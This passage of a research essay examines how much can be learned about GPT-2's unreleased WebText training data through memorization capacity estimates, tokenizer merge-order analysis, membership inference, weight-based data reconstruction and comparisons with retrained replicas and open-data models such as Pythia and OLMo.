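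This conclusion needs better controls. The completed idioms are more predictable than the Wikipedia text as well as memorized, since an idiom has one correct ending and most sentences have several. A better comparison would be with equally confident predictions that don't rely on memorized phrases, such as a name that GPT-2 can copy from earlier in the prompt. The removal experiment also used only memorized idioms, so it can't show that the first layer matters more for recall than for other predictions.

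Facts are less suitable than idioms for this kind of study. Haviv and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium on 17,855 factual statements, and it completed 786 correctly. The two stages appeared again, but the correct word's average probability dropped from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. The researchers examined 100 statements by hand and found that 82 had more than one correct ending among the model's top five predictions.

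The idiom method works without WebText only for phrases that are common everywhere. It may not apply to a private address or a log file that appeared in one document. OpenWebText could help test this. Since idioms are part of general English, their counts in OpenWebText should be close to those in WebText, and researchers could check whether the two stages look different for the rarest idioms.

### How much could 124 million weights hold?

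Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model of a given size can memorize. They trained small models with GPT-2's architecture on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and a model can predict it only by memorizing it. As they added sequences, the total amount the models stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

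Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts that each model saw 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits for models that memorized random labels. The table applies each measurement to GPT-2 small.

| Source | Material memorized | Bits per weight | Total for 124 million weights |
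|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.6 | 56 MB |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Artificial facts | 2 | 31 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 12 MB |

Even the highest estimate of GPT-2 small's capacity is far below what storing WebText would take. The model's loss of 2.89 nats is 4.17 bits per token, so storing all 9 billion or so tokens exactly would take about 38 billion bits beyond what the model can already predict. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 446 million bits, or 1.2 percent of that. This is 56 bits for each of WebText's 8 million documents, enough for about 13 tokens. The real amount must be lower, because the same weights also have to store general patterns of English. GPT-2 small can't have memorized most of WebText, and what it did memorize is probably concentrated in strings that occur many times.

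This estimate also casts doubt on Carlini and colleagues' report that GPT-2's loss was roughly 10 percent lower on its training data than on test data at all model sizes. For GPT-2 small, a 10 percent difference would be 0.29 nats per token, but memorizing 446 million bits would lower the average training loss by only about 0.03 nats. The largest GPT-2 could store about 5.6 billion bits, enough to lower its loss by 0.43 nats, so a 10 percent difference is plausible for that model. The gap for GPT-2 small is probably much smaller, unless the training pages were easier to predict for some other reason.

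## How much of the missing data can be inferred from GPT-2 itself?

GPT-2 small can't have stored more than about 1 percent of WebText word for word, but recording a corpus's general composition takes far less information than recording its text. Besides the weights, OpenAI released GPT-2's tokenizer and a large collection of the model's output, and both could reveal something about the text the company collected.

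### The order of the tokenizer's merges

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens within the words of some training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,000 merges, and the public files list them in the order they were made. The first four join a space to "t", a space to "a", "h" to "e", and "i" to "n".

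Each merge implies that no other pair was more common in the text at that step. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this to estimate how much of each kind of text a tokenizer's builders had used. Suppose a share α of the text was English and the rest was Python code, and take these invented counts:

- "he" occurs 24,000 times per megabyte of English and 6,000 times per megabyte of Python.
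- "se" occurs 8,000 times per megabyte of English and 18,000 times per megabyte of Python.

If the tokenizer merged "he" first, then

24α + 6(1 − α) ≥ 8α + 18(1 − α)

so α is at least 43 percent. A later merge might favour a pair with counts of 3,000 and 9,000 over one with counts of 5,000 and 1,000, which would mean that α is at most 80 percent. Thousands of merges, each compared with every competing pair, can narrow the range much further. Because the counts come from samples of each kind of text and not from the hidden text itself, there may be no α that satisfies every inequality. The method therefore looks for the mixture that violates them least.

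The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages. It rose to about 1.3 points for mixtures of web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, which share much more vocabulary.

Hayase and colleagues estimated that the training data for GPT-2's tokenizer was 83.6 percent web pages, 15.4 percent books, 0.7 percent code, 0.1 percent academic papers and no Wikipedia. The lack of Wikipedia fits OpenAI's account of removing it. The share of books is surprising, since 15.4 percent of WebText would be about 6 GB. They suggest that WebText may contain more books than OpenAI's paper implies.

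However, the method may be counting good web writing as books. Its sample of web pages came from Common Crawl, which OpenAI had rejected as a source for WebText. If Reddit's users tend to link to edited prose, WebText's word patterns could fall between those of Common Crawl and those of books. Such a mismatch can increase the method's error. When Hayase and colleagues used counts from Wikipedia for tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points, even though languages are easy to tell apart. They also estimated that books made up 7 to 26 percent of the training data for each of the ten commercial tokenizers they studied. The estimate for Meta's LLaMA tokenizer was 23.1 percent, while Meta reported 4.5 percent for the model's own training data. Hayase and colleagues think Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, but a method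 that overestimates books would give the same result.

As a control, a researcher could train a new tokenizer on OpenWebText and run the same analysis. If the result were also about 15 percent books, the GPT-2 estimate would be weak evidence that WebText contained real books.

### Tokens that GPT-2 barely learned

The tokenizer is evidence about WebText only to the extent that OpenAI built it from the same text, and some of its tokens suggest that the tokenizer's text differed from the model's training data. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that gave *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a paper on detecting under-trained tokens, its title. Hayase and colleagues link such "glitch tokens", which can make a model behave strangely, to mismatches between the two texts, because a model learns little about a token that it rarely reads. The username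 must have been common in the tokenizer's text, which perhaps included pages that OpenAI later filtered out.

A rare token doesn't always indicate a mismatch. BPE might create a token for "xample" on the way to "example", which would then almost never appear alone. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by counting tokens in the held-out WebText sample. If token frequency were inversely proportional to rank, even the 50,000th most common token would occur about 230 times in 130 million tokens. A token that never occurs in the sample and isn't a fragment of a longer token probably came from text that OpenAI left out of WebText.

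This problem also limits a newer method. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate a token's frequency from its position in the merge order, using the relation between position and frequency in corpora whose tokens they can count. Their mean error was as low as 3 percent. But the estimate depends only on a token's position, so an under-trained token would get the same estimate as its neighbours. They acknowledge that a tokenizer and its model may be trained on different text. For GPT-2, counting tokens in the held-out sample is simpler and more direct.

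### What GPT-2 writes

GPT-2's output is a more direct source, because training pushed its probabilities towards those of WebText. Its average loss on new WebText pages has two parts:

loss = H(WebText) + KL(WebText ‖ GPT-2)

H is the entropy, or how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between WebText's probabilities and GPT-2's. If the divergence were zero, GPT-2 would write text that was statistically the same as new WebText pages. Cho and colleagues relied on a weaker form of this idea when they trained SAEs on text the models had generated.

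OpenAI published 250,000 samples from each of the four GPT-2 models, drawing every token with the probability the model assigned it. It published another 250,000 per model with each token restricted to the 40 most likely at that step. The unrestricted samples are better evidence about WebText because the restriction removes rare words and makes common ones more frequent.

Even the unrestricted samples differ substantially from WebText. GPT-2 small's loss on OpenWebText is 0.58 nats per token higher than the largest model's, so its divergence from that corpus is at least 0.58 nats per token. Its divergence from WebText is probably similar. OpenAI's simple detectors distinguished unrestricted samples from real WebText documents with mid-70s to high-80s percent accuracy, depending on the model, and restricted samples with mid-90s percent accuracy. An accuracy of 75 percent implies a total variation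 distance of at least 0.5.

GPT-2 could still write about subjects in roughly the right proportions even if its individual pages are unconvincing. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimate a model's training mixture by sorting its output into categories and correcting for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of news as news but also gives that label to 20 percent of fiction. If it labels 62 percent of a model's output as news, the true share π satisfies

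0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.62

and π is 60 percent. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a related method that also uses the model's loss on each category, to correct for differences between the output's proportions and those of the training data.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 models that they had trained on known mixtures of seven categories. The method assigned 88 percent of the mixture to the right category when web text dominated, 76 percent when the mixture was balanced and 50 percent when books dominated.

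They also replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training tokens with toxic text. The estimates of the toxic share were 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 percent, in the right order but 2 to 3 points too high. That error is about as large as the reported difference in toxicity between WebText and OpenWebText, so the method couldn't show which corpus is more toxic.

Similar sources pose an even greater difficulty. When Luo and colleagues tried to separate Common Crawl from C4, a filtered version of it, accuracy for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA fell from 95 to 42 percent. WebText and OpenWebText are probably also too similar for this kind of analysis to separate. The held-out sample is better for estimating broad proportions, because it consists of real WebText pages and needs no correction for GPT-2's mistakes.

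### Testing whether a page was in WebText

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest test counts a page as a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. But loss depends mostly on how predictable the page is. A standard licence agreement that wasn't in GPT-2's training data may have a lower loss than a poem GPT-2 trained on 12 times. Memorization could have lowered GPT-2 small's average training loss by about 0.03 nats per token, and loss varies much more than that between ordinary pages.

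A better test compares GPT-2 with a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the page:

score = L_reference − L_GPT-2

If GPT-2 has a loss of 1.5 on the licence and 3.4 on the poem, the licence is the more likely member under the simple test because its loss is lower. If the reference model's losses are 1.5 and 3.7, subtracting GPT-2's losses gives scores of 0 and 0.3, so the poem is the more likely member. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) extends this to many reference models, some trained with the page and some without, and checks which group's losses are more like the tested model's.

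In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with GPT-2's architecture on parts of C4 to see how well LiRA could work. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a model with 140 million weights, close to the size of GPT-2 small, the AUC was 0.683 with 128 reference models. None of the seven sizes they trained for a single pass at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per weight reached 0.7. Citing *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) among others, Hayes and colleagues say that simpler tests without reference models often barely beat guessing under controlled conditions.

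GPT-2 might be more vulnerable to membership inference because OpenAI made about 12 passes over WebText. For a 44-million-weight model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. But WebText has about 73 tokens for each of GPT-2 small's weights, which leaves less capacity to memorize any one page. Outsiders would also have to train their reference models on OpenWebText, so a page that was never in WebText might score highly because its formatting resembles WebText's.

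Suppose, optimistically, that a membership test on GPT-2 small achieved an AUC of 0.683 and that its scores followed normal distributions. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of pages outside WebText would catch about 17 percent of the pages in it. If 29 percent of OpenWebText's pages were in WebText, a flagged page would have about a 57 percent chance of being in WebText, which is better than 29 percent but far from proof.

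Membership inference works better on many documents together than on one. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that it works on language models only when documents are combined in this way. Averaging the scores of n independent documents reduces the random variation by a factor of √n. In the example, if 25 pages were either all in WebText or all absent, their average score would have an AUC of about 0.99. With a weaker test, whose AUC was 0.55 for single pages, reaching the same AUC would take about 340 pages. A researcher might use this to test whether WebText included a certain website, provided that the reference model doesn't do worse on that site for an unrelated reason.

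### Why a low loss can't prove membership

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even an accurate test can't prove that a developer used a particular document. Proof requires knowing the test's false positive rate, the probability that it would flag the document if the model had not trained on it. Measuring this rate directly would require retraining the model without the document, which nobody can do without the rest of the data.

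To test whether a model's training data can be identified, researchers often compare it with text from after the model's cutoff date, which can't have been in the training data. But newer text mentions different people and events, so a test may only be detecting its age. The held-out WebText sample largely avoids this problem for GPT-2 because it comes from the same corpus as the training data, and few models have such a good sample of text known to be outside their training data.

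Even so, the sample can show only how often a test wrongly flags a typical WebText page. A particular page may be unusually easy for GPT-2 to predict for reasons unrelated to membership, such as quoting another page that was in WebText. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests frequently flagged non-members similar to real members. They concluded that these tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model memorized, but not which of them the developer trained on. On the web, such a group might be one news agency story published by several newspapers.

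Random strings allow a sounder test. Suppose a website assigned an article a random nine-digit number. A researcher could compare GPT-2's loss on that number with its loss on 999,999 random alternatives. If the number wasn't in GPT-2's training data, the chance that it has the lowest loss is one in a million. Zhang, Das and colleagues propose adding such numbers to new documents. It is too late to do this for WebText, but old pages already contain order numbers, software identifiers and other random strings. The test needs neither WebText nor retraining. GPT-2 had generated the strings that OpenAI confirmed for Carlini and colleagues, but this test could also detect strings memorized too weakly to generate. A positive result would show that the number was somewhere in WebText, but not which page it came from.

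*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reconstruct a candidate text, and reports consistently better detection than tests that only measure the model's existing behaviour. This method could make membership inference on GPT-2 more accurate, but without a known false positive rate it still wouldn't prove that a particular page was in WebText.

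### From the weights back to the data

Another approach is to look for text that would produce the same change in the weights as the original training. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, developed a method called SELECT for models that someone has trained further on a small, private dataset. It needs the weights before and after that training, θ₀ and θ_f. It searches a public corpus for a set of texts whose combined training step points from one towards the other, which means making this sum large:

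Σ −∇L(x, θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

SELECT adds texts one at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen. Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to be alike.

In one test, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to sort news articles into four topics. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, which the trained model labelled. A new model trained on these passages was 80 percent accurate, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the original data. On film reviews, accuracy was 64 percent with SELECT, 55 percent with random passages and 81 percent with the original data.

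The selected passages were useful substitutes, but they were only slightly closer to the original articles than random passages were. On a measure of how far apart two datasets are in meaning, the selected passages scored 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages and about 0.69 for genuine training examples. SELECT did better when the corpus it searched included some of the real training data, so it may be able to find original documents when they are available.

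*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to estimate how much of the training data came from each category of text. It creates artificial checkpoints between the starting and final weights, measures how strongly each category pushes the model towards the final weights, and converts the results into proportions. For GPT-2 small, the average error was 10.4 percentage points per category, compared with 15.4 for always guessing equal shares and 14.1 for adding up membership tests. The best version first had to learn from dozens of other models trained on known mixtures.

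Neither method applies to GPT-2's original training, because OpenAI never published the model's initial random weights. A researcher could substitute a new random set, but the gradients there would probably reveal little about WebText. At the start of training, almost any English page teaches a model the same basic facts, such as which words are common. Differences between pages affect the gradients more later in training, but the weights from that stage are also unknown. SELECT also requires the number of training steps, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

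WebText's size is another obstacle. In the news experiment, GPT-2 medium had over 500 weights for every token of the private dataset. GPT-2 small has about one weight for every 73 tokens of WebText, so the traces of individual pages must overlap far more.

The proportions of different kinds of text in the training data are easier to infer from GPT-2 than particular documents are, because thousands of weak traces can add up to a usable estimate. This advantage holds only for broad categories, though, and researchers can measure those more accurately with WebText's held-out sample. GPT-2 is most useful as evidence about distinctive strings, especially random ones, which are unlikely to be in the sample.

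## Would a model with public training data answer the question instead?

Some questions that can't be answered for GPT-2 could be answered for another model. A researcher can train a new model with GPT-2's architecture on OpenWebText, or switch to a model family whose makers published the training text. The researcher then knows the training data, but the results are about a different set of weights. Whether they also apply to GPT-2 depends on how much separately trained models have in common.

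### Training GPT-2 again on OpenWebText

In 2019, Gokaslan and colleagues trained OpenGPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They adapted the code of Grover, an existing language model, and kept most of its settings. OpenGPT-2's perplexities were similar to those of OpenAI's model on most datasets. Karpathy later used nanoGPT to train a model the size of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText.

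The most useful replicas for interpretability come from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021), which trained five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps each. The runs differ in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. CRFM saved 610 checkpoints per run, which let researchers study how a GPT-2 model develops during training. OpenAI published no checkpoints from partway through training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, evaluates GPT-2 small at steps from 0 to 400,000, which matches the length of CRFM's runs.

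CRFM's models differ slightly from GPT-2's design. During training, some numbers in the attention layers became too large for the 16-bit format, and runs crashed. CRFM fixed this by computing those numbers in 32 bits and scaling them down according to the layer's number. The scaling changes what the architecture computes. Training can compensate by making some weights larger, but loading the finished weights into ordinary GPT-2 code, which lacks the scaling, will produce wrong outputs.

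The length of training probably differs too. If CRFM used OpenAI's batch size and full-length sequences, 400,000 steps cover about 210 billion tokens, or 23 passes over OpenWebText. OpenAI reportedly made about 12 passes over WebText.

With a retrained model, researchers can count how often a feature occurs in the actual training text, or remove some documents and train again. Retraining takes a lot of computing. Giles Thomas, who trains models of about this size on a single machine, reports about 23,000 tokens per second in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* At that speed, one pass over OpenWebText takes four and a half days, and 12 passes take nearly eight weeks. The experiment needs at least two models, and preferably several seeds of each, to separate the effect of the missing documents from chance.

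### How much depends on the random seed

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used CRFM's models to measure how many neurons recur from one training run to another. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set through all five small models. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With 36,864 neurons to choose from, the best match will look fairly good even by chance. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer:

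excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match − best random match)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 small, 4.16 percent of neurons (about 1,530) passed, compared with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M. For GPT-2 medium they report 1.23 percent, although their count of 1,253 out of 98,304 comes to 1.27 percent.

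The five models had the same architecture and training text, so differences in the corpus can't explain the missing matches. If OpenAI released WebText and someone trained a new GPT-2 small on it, around 96 percent of the new model's neurons would probably still have no close counterpart in OpenAI's model. Gurnee and colleagues compared the replicas only with each other. The share of neurons that recurs in OpenAI's model could be lower, because its training differed in more than the seed.

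The neurons that do recur are mostly easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or word piece. In GPT-2 medium, 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. In all five medium models, neurons that make a set of related tokens more likely also became more common after the middle layers, and those that make such a set less likely became more common at the very end of the network. A replica is therefore better evidence about which kinds of neurons OpenAI's GPT-2 contains than about any particular neuron.

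Universal neurons may also matter more than their number suggests. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that setting all non-universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions very little. This is hard to believe if it means that GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 95 percent of its neurons, so the result needs an independent check. The same study found that universal neurons tend to stay universal. According to *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), over 80 percent of them stayed universal between training steps 100,000 and 300,000.

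Attention heads, which move information between tokens, also vary. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models of several sizes, including GPT-2 small on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. They compared each head with its closest match in the same layer of another run, judged by where the heads attended in 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer in GPT-2 small was also around the middle. The activations that pass from layer to layer were more alike across runs than the heads were, which may be why models with different heads make similar predictions.

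Heads also matched better across runs when Bali and colleagues used AdamW, which handles weight decay (a penalty on large weights) differently from ordinary Adam. Perplexity hardly changed, so two training methods can produce nearly the same perplexity even if one makes heads less reproducible.

### OpenAI's model against five replicas

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five replicas on indirect-object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ran each model on two prompts with different answers and copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from the first run into the second. If the model then preferred the first run's answer, those heads carried the answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this worked for more than 90 percent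 of 2,048 prompt pairs.

All six models completed between 98.9 and 99.8 percent of the sentences correctly. In each replica, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. In OpenAI's model, which has 144 heads, the smallest sufficient set had three.

The cause could be WebText, the length of training, CRFM's change to attention, or chance. If OpenAI's model were a sixth run of the same recipe, and one of the six runs was unusual, there would be a one-in-six chance that it was OpenAI's. Chance is a serious possibility because He and colleagues also tested ten runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in their seed, and the number of heads that were sufficient varied. One head was sufficient in two runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the last run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

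The number of heads also depends on the 90 percent threshold. Two nearly identical models could get different counts if a pair of heads works for 89 percent of prompts in one and 91 percent in the other, because only the second pair passes. In one Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts for which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent.

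Agreement among five replicas is therefore weak evidence for a claim about OpenAI's model. Even if 45 percent of all possible runs lacked a property, five runs would all have it about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### Lower loss, worse at following instructions

Thomas's experiments show that two models can also differ in behaviour that their loss doesn't predict. Thomas trained GPT-2-style models on FineWeb, then trained each one further on examples of instructions and answers until its loss on held-out examples started to rise. Another language model marked the results out of 100. The table shows selected scores.

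| Model | Loss on FineWeb (nats) | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 medium | 3.23 | 42.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.50 | 25.7 |
| Thomas's model with the lowest loss | 3.32 | 18.8 |
| Thomas's model with the highest score | 3.42 | 20.3 |
| Thomas's model with the highest loss, trained on educational pages | 4.17 | 17.6 |

Thomas's models had two advantages that make their lower losses less impressive. They trained on other parts of FineWeb, so the test text was closer to their training data than to GPT-2's. They also have 163 million weights to GPT-2 small's 124 million, because they use separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them. These advantages make their lower instruction scores more puzzling. A bug in the scoring program changed the ranking of Thomas's own models, but the main result held after Thomas fixed it.

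Thomas first suspected that OpenAI had trained for longer. Doubling the training from 3.2 to 6.4 billion tokens raised the score by about one point over the most similar earlier model. Thomas treats differences of a point or two as noise, and when the same answers were marked again, one of the two longer-trained models had almost no lead. Doubling the training is a weak test of the idea, since 12 passes over WebText come to more than 100 billion tokens.

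Dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, was another possible explanation, but a model that Thomas trained with it scored poorly. Better training text may be part of the answer, since the models trained on educational pages scored better than their high loss would suggest. The puzzle was still unsolved at the start of a fourth post, which looks at dropout in the instruction training.

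CRFM's replicas could help narrow this down without any new pretraining. If the five small models scored about as well as OpenAI's model on Thomas's test, the cause would probably be something they share with OpenAI's model, such as long training or text that Reddit users linked to. If all five scored below 20, the cause would more likely be something specific to OpenAI's data or methods.

### What open models make possible

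Pythia, released in 2023, has public training text, a public data order, and checkpoints from throughout training. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) added 45 runs, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. They released about 7,000 more checkpoints, or roughly 150 per run.

The research institute Ai2 develops the OLMo models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data". The newest release, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on November 30, 2026, follows Pythia's approach with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 published their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints.

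When the training text is available, researchers can search it for exact phrases. A common method uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. A program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the section of the list it has to search, and their positions give the count. For a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, each search takes about 42 steps.

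Ai2's OLMoTrace highlights passages in a model's answers that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. This establishes that a string was in the data, which outsiders usually can't establish for GPT-2. It doesn't prove that the model learned the string from the documents shown, and it can miss a copy with different punctuation.

Public training data also lets researchers measure how often a feature is active. Ai2 trained the smallest Olmicro model in about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. Running a finished model over text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so counting a feature over the entire training set might take around eight hours on the same machine, plus the time for the SAE.

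Merullo and colleagues have completed a study that needed open training data. They found that OLMo-7B consistently formed good linear maps from subjects to answers once a subject and its answer had appeared together about 1,000 times in training.

GPT-2's public data can't support a study like this. With 12 passes over WebText, a pair would appear together 1,000 times in training if it occurred in about 80 documents. The held-out sample has about 3 percent as many documents as WebText, so it would contain such a pair two or three times on average, and about 7 percent of these pairs would be missing from the sample. OpenWebText would give larger counts, but with an unknown bias for each pair.

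Checkpoints let researchers study how a mechanism changes during training. According to *Representational drift in a code model*, one group traced 906 facts to individual neurons at different points in OLMo-7B's training. Between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart, at most 10.2 percent of the top neurons were the same. Researchers could repeat this with CRFM's replicas, but not with OpenAI's GPT-2.

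Researchers who switch to a model with public training data don't get a direct answer about GPT-2, since a threshold measured in OLMo-7B may not apply to it. Olmicro is an even less direct substitute. 80 percent of its layers use a recurrent design instead of ordinary attention, so a result about GPT-2's attention heads may have no equivalent in those layers.

### Why researchers still choose GPT-2 small

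The amount of earlier work on GPT-2 small is now a better reason to use it than convenience, since Pythia-160M has the same number of layers, heads and dimensions and is just as easy to run. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, including backup heads that can take over when the main ones are removed. Anyone with a new method for finding such mechanisms can test it on this case. GPT-2 also has many public SAEs and labelled features, and a researcher who switches to Pythia may have to rebuild some of these first.

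This reason holds for questions about GPT-2's finished weights and for research on tools such as SAEs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trained SAEs for OpenAI's GPT-2 small on a corpus of stories. The aim was to compare SAEs with one another, so it didn't matter that WebText was unavailable.

People who write training software choose GPT-2 small for their own reasons. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) says that it takes little compute to train and is documented well enough to check. The paper's target was the published result of llm.c, another reproduction of GPT-2, which reached a loss of about 3.29 nats after 9.89 billion tokens of FineWeb. This kind of work needs GPT-2's design and a published training recipe, but not OpenAI's weights or data.

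The existing research on GPT-2 is a poor reason to choose it for questions about frequency, memorization or the origins of a behaviour. Researchers can't learn from papers on its induction heads which training pages helped to form them. It makes more sense to start with a model whose training data is public and then check which parts of the result can be tested on GPT-2, as Stolfo and colleagues did with their token-frequency neurons.

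Relying on one model is also risky. Bali and colleagues warn that a circuit found in a single training run may be an accident of that run. CRFM's replicas make this easy to check because they share GPT-2's tokenizer and nearly all of its architecture. If a mechanism found in OpenAI's model also appears in the replicas and in Pythia's ten runs, it probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to WebText.
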